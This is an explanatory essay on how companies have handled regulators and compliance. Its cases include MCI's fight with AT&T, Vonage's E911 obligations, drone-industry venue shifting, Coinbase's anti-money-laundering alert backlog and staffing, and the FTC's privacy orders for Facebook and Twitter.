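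The FCC's commissioners split three to three on MCI's application. After the government named a seventh commissioner, MCI lobbied hard, and the FCC approved the application about a year after McGowan arrived. The approval covered only private lines, which connect fixed points for a particular customer. AT&T kept challenging MCI's every move, and MCI built its towers under the threat of an FCC order to stop.

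After raising more than $30 million from investors in 1972, MCI's William McGowan moved the headquarters from New York to Washington to be near the regulators. MCI spent so much of the money on litigation that people joked it was a law firm with an antenna on the roof, according to the encyclopedia entry *McGowan, William George*. In December 1973 a federal judge ordered AT&T to connect MCI to the Bell network. Between 1975 and 1978 the two companies fought a series of FCC cases over whether MCI could sell long-distance service. McGowan also led the push to break up the Bell System. American Heritage argues that AT&T contributed to its own downfall by defending its monopoly so fiercely.

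MCI's survival makes its approach look safer than it was. The company would have failed if one vote on the seven-member commission had gone the other way, and McGowan could afford the later cases only because investors had put up the money. Other small firms could most easily copy his study of the regulator. He worked out which way it was moving before he bought into the company, which took time but little money.

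### Vonage denies that it is a telephone company

Vonage's customers plugged an ordinary telephone into an adapter, which turned speech into data and sent it over any broadband connection. They could take the adapter to another city or country and keep the same number. Vonage said it did not know where its customers were when they made calls.

In September 2003 the Minnesota commission ruled that Vonage's service was a telephone service under state law and gave the company 30 days to comply. It declined to decide what the service was under federal law. This mattered because federal law distinguishes a telecommunications service, whose provider has the duties of a common carrier, from an information service, which Congress left largely unregulated. Vonage asked the FCC to override the state and also sued in federal court, where in October a judge held that it sold an information service and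 barred Minnesota from regulating it as a telephone company.

The FCC sided with Vonage in November 2004, but for a different reason. A state may normally regulate calls that begin and end within its borders. Since nobody could tell which of Vonage's calls those were, the FCC concluded that Minnesota could not regulate them without also regulating interstate calls, which were under the FCC's authority. The ruling also overrode comparable rules in other states. William Wilhelm, who had represented Vonage before the FCC, wrote in *Federal Preemption* (2005) that an appeals court soon upheld the ban on Minnesota's rules, while California appealed the FCC's ruling.

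The FCC's ruling spared Vonage the prospect of separate telephone rules in every state but expressly left its regulatory category open. Commissioner Michael Copps, who agreed with the result, wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps* (2004) that the industry still needed "rules of the road". The FCC also told Vonage not to take the ruling as a signal to stop working on emergency calls (Converge Digest, 2004), but it attached no deadline or penalty to that expectation.

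Vonage had won because it didn't know where its customers were. Emergency services need to know exactly that.

### Emergency calls and the 120 days

Some internet phone users who dialled 911 reached administrative lines that were not always staffed, Pelofsky reported for Reuters. In the best-known case, a Vonage customer in Florida called 911 for her sick baby and got a recording, and she said her daughter died because of the delay, according to Light Reading's *Cable Meets FCC's New VoIP E911 Requirements*.

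On 19 May 2005 the FCC ordered internet calling providers to supply full emergency calling, but it still did not say whether internet calling was a telecommunications service. It based the order, *E911 Requirements for IP-Enabled Services* (2005), on its general responsibility for safety in communications and its control of telephone numbers. Those powers applied whichever category was correct, so the question Vonage had spent two years disputing did not affect its most expensive obligation. The order covered any internet service whose users could both call ordinary telephones and receive calls from them, because those users could reasonably expect 911 to work. A small company could avoid the duty only by not offering such a service.

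Providers had to meet these requirements:

| Requirement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| An address for each customer, collected before service started, and a way to update it | Customers moved their adapters and might not say so |
| Every 911 call sent to the emergency centre for that address, over the dedicated 911 network | Local telephone companies, which competed with the providers, ran much of the network |
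| The caller's number and address delivered with the call | Each provider had to find out what each centre could receive |
| A plain warning about the limits of the service, with a record that each customer had understood it, and warning stickers | Existing customers had to reply |
| A letter to the FCC describing compliance | The provider had to put its shortfall on record |

The warnings were due on 29 July, when the rules took effect, and the rest 120 days later, on 28 November. Providers had a little over six months from the vote in May. The FCC called the period "aggressively short" but thought further delay too dangerous. Mobile telephone companies had been given years to do similar work (RCR Wireless, *Wireless had years to deploy E911, VoIP to be given 120 days*). AT&T, which also sold internet calling, warned that it might have to cut customers off.

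Getting customers to acknowledge the warnings was easier, but the FCC postponed the deadline more than once. Meyerson of the Associated Press reported that when 99 per cent of Vonage's customers had responded, about 10,000 accounts still stood to lose service.

The network was much harder. Calls pass through selective routers, switches that direct each 911 call to the right centre. Vonage told the FCC that there was no complete list of these routers or of the centres each one served, and that staff at some centres could not identify their own router. Vonage had to compile this information itself. By the deadline it had spent more than $50 million and had 125 people working on the project full time, according to *Vonage Markets on Despite FCC E911 Order* (Mark, 2005). This was a large commitment to a single rule, as the whole company had 1,790 employees at the end of 2006, according to its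 *Form 10-K*.

Even so, only 26 per cent of Vonage's roughly one million customers had the full service on 28 November. According to the company's filing, quoted in *Vonage says Bell companies triggered E911 crisis*, it could transmit a number and registered address for all its customers and had connected 90 per cent of them to selective routers. The last step, from router to emergency centre, was incomplete. Vonage blamed some local telephone companies for obstruction but credited Verizon with cooperating and said nearly all of Verizon's area would be ready on time.

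Other providers did better. SunRocket had equipped 96 per cent of its more than 50,000 subscribers, Kerr reported for the Associated Press. Cable companies that followed their industry's technical standard already complied, because the standard had included emergency calling from the start. An industry survey before the deadline had projected that two-thirds of all internet telephone users would have the service, according to California Healthline's *Unclear Whether Internet Providers Met Deadline To Connect 911 Calls*. These figures weaken Vonage's claim that the task was impossible in the time, but they don't quite refute it, because SunRocket, with a twentieth of Vonage's customers, may have had far fewer emergency centres to reach.

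Earlier in November the FCC had relaxed its position slightly. It no longer expected providers to disconnect customers without full E911 service, but they had to stop marketing and refuse new customers wherever they couldn't provide it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2005). Vonage asked for a waiver and said it would "absolutely not" stop signing people up. Two weeks later it announced that it was fully compliant. Techdirt's *How Vonage's Non-Compliance With E911 Is Reported As Compliance* (2005) rightly questioned the claim, since Vonage's own forecast was 61 per cent compliance by the end of the year.

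Coverage then rose quickly. Vonage's chief executive, Jeffrey Citron, told Congress in March 2006 that it had reached 70 per cent (*Oral Statement of Jeffrey A. Citron*, 2006), and the company later reported more than 93 per cent, according to Light Reading. Some emergency centres still refused internet calls because the law protected them and the provider from lawsuits over ordinary and mobile calls but not over internet calls. The FCC had declined to grant that protection. Citron credited the FCC's rules with helping Vonage to build the service so fast. He had an interest in pleasing the committee, but his remark fits the fact that Vonage built in less than a year something it had not built while it was only expected to try.

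### Moving a dispute to a friendlier government

Internet calling companies also looked to Congress for relief. A Senate committee approved a bill to let providers get waivers and keep adding customers, but the full Senate had not voted on it by the deadline. Political scientists use the term "venue shifting" for asking one public authority to undo another's restrictions. Vonage had already done this successfully when it took Minnesota's order to the FCC.

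Yue and Wang (2023), in *Policy Learning in Nascent Industries' Venue Shifting*, measured the tactic among makers and users of small drones. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates the safety of drone flights, while states and local governments regulate privacy and land use. Yue and Wang counted 797 local bans in 27 states, some on flying over parks or schools and a few on all drones. They also tracked the lobbyists that four drone trade associations hired in all 50 state capitals from 2013 to 2019. By 2019, 16 states had passed laws that took away some or all of their towns' power to regulate drones. A 2017 Utah law removed it completely, while Florida let towns keep rules against such things as voyeurism and reckless endangerment.

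The associations hired more lobbyists in states with more local bans, especially where the state voted more Republican than the places with the bans. Where that political gap was wide, a rise from no bans to five was associated with about 0.3 more lobbyists, but where it was narrow, the same rise was associated with slightly fewer. The associations were also more active where a state had already overruled its towns on e-cigarettes or on services such as ridesharing. They held fewer educational events and conferences in states with more local bans, which suggests they gave up on persuading local residents. Success in other states also seemed to encourage them, but this effect disappeared when the researchers tested all the influences together.

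Each extra lobbyist was associated with a rise of 0.04 on a scale from zero to two for how far the state overruled its towns, which is large relative to the average of 0.09. Lobbying probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the study's theory is that associations hire lobbyists where they expect to win. Yue and Wang try to correct for this by weighting states by the number of model-aircraft events held there, because these events should help drone companies organise without directly affecting legislators. But states with many such events probably also have more voters who like drones. The study is better evidence about where young industries take their disputes than about how much lobbying achieves.

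The telephone case shows that small companies can settle which regulator and rules apply to them without policy staff of their own. They pooled their money in associations, which could infer how a state was likely to act from its politics and its treatment of other industries. In an interview with Columbia Business School, Yue said that unclear authority lets an industry pick the regulator it expects to be more favourable. Residents lose influence as a result, because people who oppose a technology usually organise best in their own towns, and a state law that overrides the town takes the decision away from there.

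### Which approach suits which firm

Accepting a regulator suits a company that is already dominant and has something to give up. AT&T could sell Western Union and keep the telephone network, and it could easily afford the accounting. But it then depended on its regulator's view of the industry, and that view changed. In an early sign of the change, the FCC split evenly over a small rival's application in the late 1960s. AT&T kept fighting as though it could still count on the FCC.

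For an entrant with little money, a narrow application like Goeken's is more realistic, since officials can grant one route without redesigning the industry. But an incumbent can do damage just by dragging out the case. Five years of delay nearly bankrupted MCI before regulators ruled on its application. An applicant needs enough money to outlast the hearings, and it should find out early whether the agency is open to the change. If the records show no sign that it is, the application will probably fail after a long wait.

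A company can gain a great deal by denying that it belongs to a regulated category. Vonage grew from 0.4 million lines at the end of 2004 to 2.2 million two years later, and the $50 million it had spent on emergency calling by the deadline was small beside the $365 million it spent on marketing in 2006 alone. Its mistake was to leave the underlying hazard largely unsolved while it won the legal argument. Customers expected 911 to work as it did on any other telephone, which was a warning that regulators would sooner or later expect the same, whatever the service's legal name. Vonage might not have been able to finish the job in 2003, because it needed access to a network that its rivals controlled, but it could at least have started mapping the emergency centres, which needed no ruling.

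Moving a dispute to another government works best when that government already disagrees with the first and the public likes the product. By 2020 more than 90 per cent of American states had overridden local rules on ridesharing, but only 13 per cent of the states with fracking had done the same for that industry, which had far less public support. Drones are a doubtful case because 54 per cent of Americans disapproved of drone flights near homes in a 2017 Pew Research Center survey. A state law can stop a town from banning drones, but the residents who wanted the ban can also complain to the state legislature.

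## Hiring and sizing the first compliance staff, as cryptocurrency exchanges did

FinCEN's 2013 guidance classed bitcoin exchanges as money transmitters. This settled their legal category in a day, at least for money laundering, whereas Vonage had argued about its category for two years. FinCEN (2013) described the guidance as a response to questions from financial institutions, law enforcement and regulators, and did not mention exchanges among them. Exchanges could still argue about whether a token was a security, but each now needed someone to check customers and report suspicious ones.

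### The duties that needed people

A money transmitter is a type of "money services business". Federal regulations (eCFR, *Rules for Money Services Businesses*) require these businesses to have a written anti-money-laundering programme within 90 days of opening and to register with FinCEN within 180 days. The 2013 guidance interpreted definitions already in force, so on a strict reading some exchanges were already late when it came out. Coinbase, founded in May 2012, would have needed its programme by that August.

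New York's BitLicense went further. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Anti-money laundering program* lists most of the extra duties.

| Duty | Federal rule | New York licence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Written procedures for verifying customers | Verify each customer when an account opens, check the name against the Treasury's sanctions list, and verify anyone who starts a transaction above $3,000 |
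| Transaction monitoring | Controls that can catch what the firm must report | Watch for possible money laundering, tax evasion and other crime |
| Suspicious-activity reports | Report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more within 30 days of detecting them | The same reports, plus notice within 24 hours when one person's crypto-to-crypto trades pass $10,000 in a day |
| Named person | Someone to assure compliance day to day | A qualified person who reports to the board or senior management at least yearly |
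| Independent check | As often as the risk warrants | At least yearly, with a written report to the regulator |

These duties depend on each other. The identity check should produce a risk rating for the customer, and that rating sets the amount at which the monitoring software raises an alert. An analyst reads the alert and decides whether to file a report. If the firm knows little about its customers, the software flags harmless trades and misses bad ones, and analysts waste hours on false alerts.

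### When to hire, and whom

A founder can meet the federal rule without hiring anyone, because the regulations do not stop a chief executive from also being the compliance officer. BitInstant's chief executive did both jobs, with the results described earlier. A firm has to end this arrangement before it applies for a licence like New York's, because the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Compliance* section requires a "qualified" officer and written, board-approved policies. Some exchanges left the state rather than apply.

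Transaction growth is a better guide to when to hire compliance staff than the licence date. The most detailed public record of an exchange that hired too late is *In the Matter of Coinbase, Inc* (2023), a consent order between the company and New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), which grants the licences. Coinbase's monthly transactions in November 2021 were 25 times their level in January 2020, which is growth of about 16 per cent a month, or a doubling in just under five months. If recruiting and training an analyst takes six months, a firm growing at that rate has to hire for about 2.4 times its current workload. Few firms would have dared to hire that far ahead, and NYDFS itself called the growth "dramatic and unexpected".

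Candidates for the first compliance post bring different skills. A former bank officer knows how to write a suspicious-activity report and what an examiner will ask to see, but bank procedures can be slow for a business whose customers move money at any hour. A former regulator knows how the agency makes decisions, but may never have had to clear a queue of alerts and can easily end up doing policy work at a start-up. An engineer can build the monitoring system but won't know which transactions matter under the law.

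Coinbase's record is a reason to hire an engineer early. Until November 2021, the company handled alerts and filings in a case-management system that NYDFS judged inadequate. When the department asked for data on suspicious activity in 2018 and 2019, Coinbase could not give a meaningful answer because it had not tracked or kept the information. Hiring more lawyers would not have fixed either problem. Federal rules also call for firms with automated systems to build their compliance procedures into those systems.

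For most exchanges, the best first hire was probably someone from a bank or payments company, with an engineer assigned to work with them from the start. Coinbase's first chief compliance officer came from PayPal. A former regulator is more useful once the firm has a compliance programme to defend.

### Reporting lines and the power to refuse

The federal rules do not specify whom the named person reports to, but New York's rules require that person to take problems to the board or senior management. New York also requires many virtual currency businesses to certify each year, by a board resolution or a senior officer's signature, that their transaction monitoring meets the state's standard (law firm Nixon Peabody, *NYDFS issues new guidance to NY virtual currency industry*, 2022). The certificate helps the compliance officer, because whoever signs it has a personal reason to ask for evidence.

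Direct access to senior management doesn't guarantee action, however. Internal and external reviews had flagged some of Coinbase's weaknesses since at least 2018, but the company was slow to fix them. Firms can also fail to notify regulators on time. In 2021 thieves used a phishing scam to get into about 6,000 Coinbase customers' accounts. The company told the Secret Service on 19 May but did not tell NYDFS until 17 September, although New York's cybersecurity rule requires notice within 72 hours. Coinbase knew to report the theft to the authorities, so it probably lacked a list of which ones to notify and who was responsible for each.

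The rules are weakest on the designated compliance officer's power to stop things. New York's regulation requires that person to follow changes in the law, keep records, review filings, escalate problems, report to the board and see to training. These duties do not include refusing a customer or delaying a product. The firm must have procedures to block illegal transactions, but the founders decide who can use them.

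One person with authority to refuse limit increases on unused accounts could have prevented a loss of more than $150 million at Coinbase. In the spring of 2021, someone posing as a company's employee opened an account in that company's name without the identification that Coinbase's policy required. The fraudster then used an online form to get the daily withdrawal limit raised fiftyfold, although the account had never been active. In a single day, the fraudster moved the money from the company's bank account into Coinbase, converted it to cryptocurrency and transferred it off the platform. Coinbase found out six days later, when the bank called. Law enforcement recovered the money.

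The most valuable power a founder can give compliance staff, and the hardest to give up, is the power to slow the intake of customers. The FCC imposed a limit on Vonage in 2005 by barring it from taking new customers wherever it couldn't provide full emergency calling. Coinbase had no such limit. Its sign-ups in May 2021 were fifteen times those of January 2020, and it left some older customers' accounts unrestricted while it reviewed their records. A firm could set a limit in advance, for example by pausing new high-risk accounts whenever the oldest unread alert is more than 20 days old.

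### How many analysts

Suppose the monitoring software raises 1,000 alerts a day and each takes an analyst 30 minutes, for a total of 500 hours of work. An analyst who spends seven hours a day on alerts clears 14 of them, so the firm needs 72 analysts. If it has 50, they clear 700 alerts a day and the backlog grows by 300, reaching 100,000 after about 11 months.

The legal trouble starts much sooner. If analysts take the oldest alert first, a new one waits until they have cleared everything ahead of it. At 700 a day, a queue of 21,000 means a wait of 30 days, and the firm reaches that point after 70 days. From then on, nobody looks at a new alert within the 30 days that federal rules allow for filing a report. At 100,000 alerts, the wait is 143 days. NYDFS counted such delays against Coinbase, though a firm might argue that its 30 days start only when an analyst sees the problem.

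A real exchange would also need more than 72 analysts, since that figure counts only those at work on a given day. Customers keep trading at weekends, when most analysts are off.

| Situation | Analysts the firm must employ |
|---|---|
| 1,000 alerts a day, seven days a week, with analysts working five days | 100 |
| The same, but half the alerts need doing again | 150 |
| The same as the first row, after alert volume doubles | 200 |

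These figures all leave out supervisors, holiday cover and the people who do deeper checks on risky customers. They are also based on alerts growing in proportion to trading, which is only roughly true.

Managers could balance the original sum without hiring anyone by raising the software's thresholds until it produces only 700 alerts a day. This is sometimes sensible, because a badly tuned system can overwhelm analysts with false alarms. To guard against abuse, New York requires firms to document their thresholds, test them and keep reviewing whether they still make sense. Better customer information is a more honest way to reduce the load. Before December 2020, Coinbase often gave new retail customers no informed risk rating, and its file on a retail customer had historically held little more than a copy of a photo ID.

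### Coinbase's backlog and settlement

NYDFS licensed Coinbase in January 2017. In 2020 it examined the company, found serious deficiencies, and had it hire a consultant, who reported in February 2021. Coinbase adopted a plan to fix the problems but could not keep up when cryptocurrency prices boomed. By the end of 2021 it had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old, and more than 14,000 customers waiting for deeper checks. NYDFS blamed the backlog largely on Coinbase's failure to predict or manage the volume of alerts and on its having too few compliance staff.

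Coinbase promised to clear the alerts by the end of February 2022 and hired more than 1,000 contractors to do it. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 people could read 100,000 alerts in a little over a week. But the company did not report that the backlog was resolved until April, and much of the work was bad. Coinbase could not train so many people adequately, and at first it had no way to audit the contractors' own quality control.

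An audit firm then sampled the work of three contractors that had together cleared about 73,000 alerts, and more than half of its sample failed. For one contractor, 96 per cent of a sample of 186 alerts of one type failed. Coinbase decided to redo about 11,000 alerts from that contractor and about 41,000 from another, roughly half the original backlog. It had signed an agreement with NYDFS in February and its own reviewers had seen serious problems by March, but it did not tell the department until July.

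Hiring in a hurry was expensive for Coinbase and damaged its credibility. A smaller team hired a year earlier would probably have done better, since analysts have to learn what normal trading looks like before they can spot an odd trade. A single company's experience can't prove this, and a team sized for 2020 would still have been far too small for late 2021.

In January 2023 Coinbase reached a $100 million settlement with the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS). Half was a fine, and Coinbase had to spend the other half on its compliance programme within 24 months. It had to follow a plan that NYDFS approved and report its spending quarterly, and the state could claim any money left unspent. NYDFS had also selected an independent monitor, who had been at work since April 2022 and was to stay for at least another year. According to Axios' *Coinbase reaches $100 million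 settlement with New York regulators over compliance shortcomings* (2023), New York had taken its first action against a licensed cryptocurrency firm, Robinhood, only in August 2022.

The split is sensible because a fine alone takes money from a firm that was already spending too little on compliance. Its weakness is that it sets a minimum in dollars but no standard for staff numbers or waiting times. Coinbase could also count the monitor's fees towards the $50 million. NYDFS used the same structure in its August 2025 settlement with the trust company Paxos. Orrick's *NYDFS announces $48.5M settlement over anti-money laundering deficiencies* (2025) reports a fine of $26.5 million and $22 million of compulsory spending. Paxos had also failed to escalate warning signs to its senior management and board, and part of the case concerned its former partnership with Binance.

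### Binance and FTX

Coinbase's compliance department could not keep up with its work, but Binance, the world's largest exchange, chose for years not to do much of that work. It let many customers trade after giving only an email address, and FinCEN found that it had failed to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions. That is worse than Coinbase's similar figure, which counted alerts, because most alerts turn out to be innocent. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, had told staff it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission".

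On 21 November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to federal charges that included failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. The Justice Department required an independent monitor for three years, and FinCEN required one for five. Chief executive Changpeng Zhao also pleaded guilty, resigned and later served a four-month sentence. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. Binance replaced Zhao with Richard Teng, a former financial regulator in Singapore and Abu Dhabi. By late 2024 the company reported having several hundred full-time compliance staff, but outsiders cannot tell whether that is enough without knowing the volume of alerts.

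FTX put its effort into policy staff. A former commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator, headed policy at its American business. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, testified to Congress, gave heavily to political campaigns and backed a Senate bill that would have put much of the industry under the CFTC. Meanwhile the exchange was letting his trading firm, Alameda Research, take customers' deposits.

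FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its new chief executive, John Ray, who had managed Enron after its collapse, told the court he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Supervisors had approved payments by posting emojis in a chat, and Ray's team could not compile a complete list of employees. A jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

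A regulator would have learned more about FTX by asking who could refuse a transfer to Alameda than by meeting its policy staff, who would have made a good impression. Compliance staff alone might not have saved FTX, because its chief executive was committing the fraud, but an officer who reported directly to an independent board would have made the fraud harder to hide.

### Cryptocurrency law in late 2026

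American exchanges still lack a market regulator of their own, so they can't be sure whether their next compliance hire should know securities law or commodities law, and the answer may change with a new administration. The Clarity Act would have divided oversight between the Securities and Exchange Commission and the CFTC, giving most of it to the much smaller CFTC. The bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Critics thought the industry preferred the CFTC because it expected lighter scrutiny, but executives denied this.

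The money-laundering duties are steadier. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), published in April, proposed new programme rules for financial firms, including money services businesses. The older requirements, with the 90-day deadline, were still in force in June. On 5 October FinCEN (2026) withdrew proposals on transfers to wallets that customers control themselves and on mixing, which pools coins to hide where they came from. It also dropped a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on many more cross-border payments and to include cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. An exchange that had hired a team to meet these proposals would not have needed it for that purpose.

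The GENIUS Act, a new federal statute on stablecoins, takes effect on 18 January 2027. Stablecoins are tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed value, usually a dollar. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, finished its main rule under the act in October 2026, covering reserves, redemption, audits and risk management. According to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), the OCC left money laundering and sanctions for a separate rule with the Treasury.

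The Treasury had proposed its own version in April. Covington's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT and Sanctions Framework* (2026) describes it as the first federal rule to require a particular type of American business to maintain a sanctions compliance programme. Sanctions law already forbade the transactions but had not required firms to have a programme for catching them. The proposal would also move stablecoin issuers out of the money services category and into one of their own, according to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*.

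A new stablecoin issuer's staffing needs depend mostly on whose identity it has to check. In June the Treasury and the banking agencies proposed limiting identity checks to customers who deal with the issuer directly. They thought it unfeasible to check everyone who later holds the coin (Sanneh 2026, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*). In August the Treasury proposed extending liability under the act to exchanges (Sanneh 2026, *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*). If both proposals survive, an issuer with a few large direct customers could manage with a small identity team and a strong sanctions team, while exchanges would still need hundreds of analysts.

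The European Union legislated for the whole sector with its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, which has applied to stablecoins since June 2024 and to exchanges and other service providers since December 2024. A firm licensed in one member state can operate in all of them. The last transitional period for existing firms ended on 1 July 2026. A separate money-laundering regulation, due to apply from July 2027, requires a firm to make one member of its management responsible for compliance and also to appoint a compliance officer. The American rule for money transmitters leaves that choice to the firm.

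### Whether the staff stay

*In-House Regulators*, an essay in a Yale law journal's online bulletin, says that firms don't necessarily undo their compliance changes once rules relax. It considers rules that, like the money-laundering rules, leave the details to the firm. Firms hire people who understand such rules, build systems for them and gather information in one place. Once a firm has paid for all this, the essay argues, it has less reason to get rid of it.

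Other factors also keep compliance staff in place after deregulation. Agencies take months or years to repeal a rule, and officials who dislike the repeal may audit firms more often in the meantime. Staff also want to keep their jobs and will try to make themselves useful in other ways. The effect is probably mild, according to the essay. This hypothesis is based on case studies and theory, not on a count of staff before and after deregulation.

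If this argument holds for the exchanges, some of their compliance spending will last much longer than the rest. A firm tends to keep a case-management system, customer records and a trained core team, but it can easily let go of contractors hired to clear a backlog. An order to spend money on compliance should therefore build more lasting capacity than a fine of the same size, especially if the regulator approves the spending plan and rejects temporary fixes.

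There is little evidence that penalties themselves produce lasting compliance staff. Coinbase hired new senior people in its legal and financial-crime teams and rebuilt its investigations software after the 2020 examination but before the fine. The monitor reported in August 2022 that Coinbase had improved, five months before the company paid anything. Supervision seems to have done more than the penalty, though the threat of a fine probably made Coinbase listen. Supervision was not enough on its own, because the backlog of unreviewed alerts grew to 100,000 while NYDFS was watching. Binance will be a better test once both its monitors have left, because it will then be free to cut the staff it has added.

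## Writing a compliance programme and having it checked, as social media companies did

Coinbase had a compliance department and written policies while 100,000 alerts went unread. A regulator can send in examiners to check whether a programme works, as New York did, but the FTC had only a few dozen privacy staff to cover most of the American economy. It therefore ordered social media companies, one at a time, to write their own privacy or security programmes and hire outside assessors to check them.

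### The parts of Facebook's programme

Facebook agreed to its order in November 2011, and the FTC made it final in July 2012. The agency had accused the company of telling users they could keep information private and then letting others see it. For example, if a user restricted a post to friends, an app that one of those friends had installed could still read it. Some members of the public also wanted a fine, but the FTC (2012) answered that it could seek one only if Facebook broke the order.

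The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had complained to the FTC about Facebook's practices. According to its *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*, Facebook had to maintain a privacy programme covering new and existing products and have it audited by an outside party within 180 days and every two years after that, for 20 years.

A compliance programme starts with a risk assessment. Facebook had to identify the foreseeable ways in which someone could collect or disclose users' information without permission. For example, a developer could use an app to gather data on users' friends and then sell it. The company then needed controls, which are measures that reduce a risk, such as a limit on what an app can request or a contract that forbids resale. Testing shows whether the controls work. Staff might pick 50 apps a month and compare the data each one took with the data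 its permissions allowed.

Certification is a signed statement that the programme meets the required standard. Under the 2012 order, the outside assessor provided the certification, and no Facebook executive had to sign one. Facebook also had to keep the material behind each assessment for three years so that the FTC could see what the assessor had relied on.

The rest of the programme depends on the risk assessment. If a company leaves a risk out, it will not write or test a control for that risk, and it may still get its certificate.

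### How the programme passed

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data about the people who took it and their friends. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 270,000 people had installed the quiz, but with their friends included, the consultancy received data on 87 million users (EPIC, 2018). Facebook knew about the transfer in 2015, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. It asked for the data to be deleted, but did not tell the affected users until 2018, after newspapers had reported the transfer.

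Facebook's assessor, the accountancy firm PwC, concluded in its report on the two years to 11 February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that they protected users. Much of Cambridge Analytica's data collection happened in 2014, before that period began, although The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018) described those two years as the period in which the consultancy obtained the data. But Facebook discovered the misuse during those two years and decided to deal with it quietly, which is arguably the worse failure for a privacy programme.

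PwC's wording helps to explain the result. It gave its opinion on the programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", so Facebook's managers described the controls and PwC judged whether they worked. Accountants often work this way. The method works well for a payroll system, where everyone agrees on what the controls should be, but much less well for a new privacy programme, where the main question is whether managers have thought of the right risks. For this reason, Megan Gray, a lawyer who studied these reports for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society in 2018, objected to calling them audits.

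The 2012 order also did not require Facebook to report incidents to the FTC or the assessor. Outsiders cannot tell whether PwC knew about Cambridge Analytica, because the copy of its report that EPIC obtained through a freedom of information request was redacted. Both possibilities are bad for the scheme, because either PwC knew and did not think the episode changed its opinion, or Facebook was able to keep its most important privacy failure from the assessor.

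### What the 2019 order added

The $5 billion penalty of July 2019 was about 9 per cent of Facebook's revenue for the previous year. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* lists three alleged violations: misrepresenting how far users could control their data, misrepresenting what Facebook made available to outsiders, and failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. The hired assessor had passed the programme that the FTC was now calling inadequate.

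The new order, which a federal court approved in April 2020, changed most of the arrangements that had failed. The FTC (2019) announced the main changes when it settled the case.

| Matter | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible staff | Employees whom Facebook chose | Compliance officers whom only an independent privacy committee of the board can remove |
| Chief executive | No personal duty | Mark Zuckerberg must certify compliance every quarter and every year, and a false certificate can bring civil and criminal penalties |
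| Assessor | Could rely on managers' descriptions | Must gather and test its own evidence and report to the board committee each quarter, and the FTC can remove it |
| New products | Covered by the general programme | A written privacy review before launch |
| Incidents | No duty to report | Facebook must document any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users, and send the record to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of discovery |

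The board committee mattered because Zuckerberg controlled most of the shareholder votes. Without it, he could have fired a compliance officer for stopping a product he wanted. The personal certificates give Zuckerberg a reason to ask questions before signing, as New York's annual certificate does for the executives of a cryptocurrency exchange.

Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that it left intact the business model that rewarded Facebook for collecting data. This is a fair criticism, since the order mostly governs how Facebook makes privacy decisions and does much less to limit what it may decide. But the stronger assessor seems to have produced more critical reports. In May 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the programme, and proposed to tighten the order again, including a ban on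 making money from minors' data. Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, disputed the agency's power to reopen the order. By January 2025 the commissioners had issued a decision on that power, according to the FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025).

### Twitter's order

Twitter came under an FTC order in March 2011, after intruders took control of its administrative tools in 2009. The order required Twitter to run a security programme and have an outsider assess it every two years for ten years. It also barred Twitter from misrepresenting how it protected the privacy and security of users' nonpublic information, according to Business Law Today's *Twitter's Deceptive Use of Customer Account Security Data*.

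From at least 2013 to 2019, Twitter asked users for a phone number or email address to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use those details to target them. More than 140 million users gave their details, according to EPIC's *FTC Penalizes Twitter for Deceptively Using User Data* (2022). In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, and the FTC banned it from profiting from the data.

The conduct went on for six years while Twitter was under the order, probably because the programme dealt with intruders, the hazard of 2009. An assessor who checks whether strangers can get into a database has no particular reason to ask how the advertising department uses the phone numbers in it. According to Digital Policy Alert, the 2022 order widened the duty to a comprehensive privacy programme with regular assessments.

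The senior staff who were to run that programme, and who knew how to follow the FTC's order, soon left. Twitter's chief privacy officer, chief information security officer and chief compliance officer all resigned about two weeks after Elon Musk bought the company in late October 2022. The order still bound Twitter, and in an internal message that The Verge published, a company lawyer warned that engineers would have to certify compliance with the FTC's requirements themselves.

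### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a compliance programme from every very large platform and search engine, whether or not the company has done anything wrong. The threshold is monthly visits by 10 per cent of the EU's population (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission, which supervises these services, added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to its list in August 2026.

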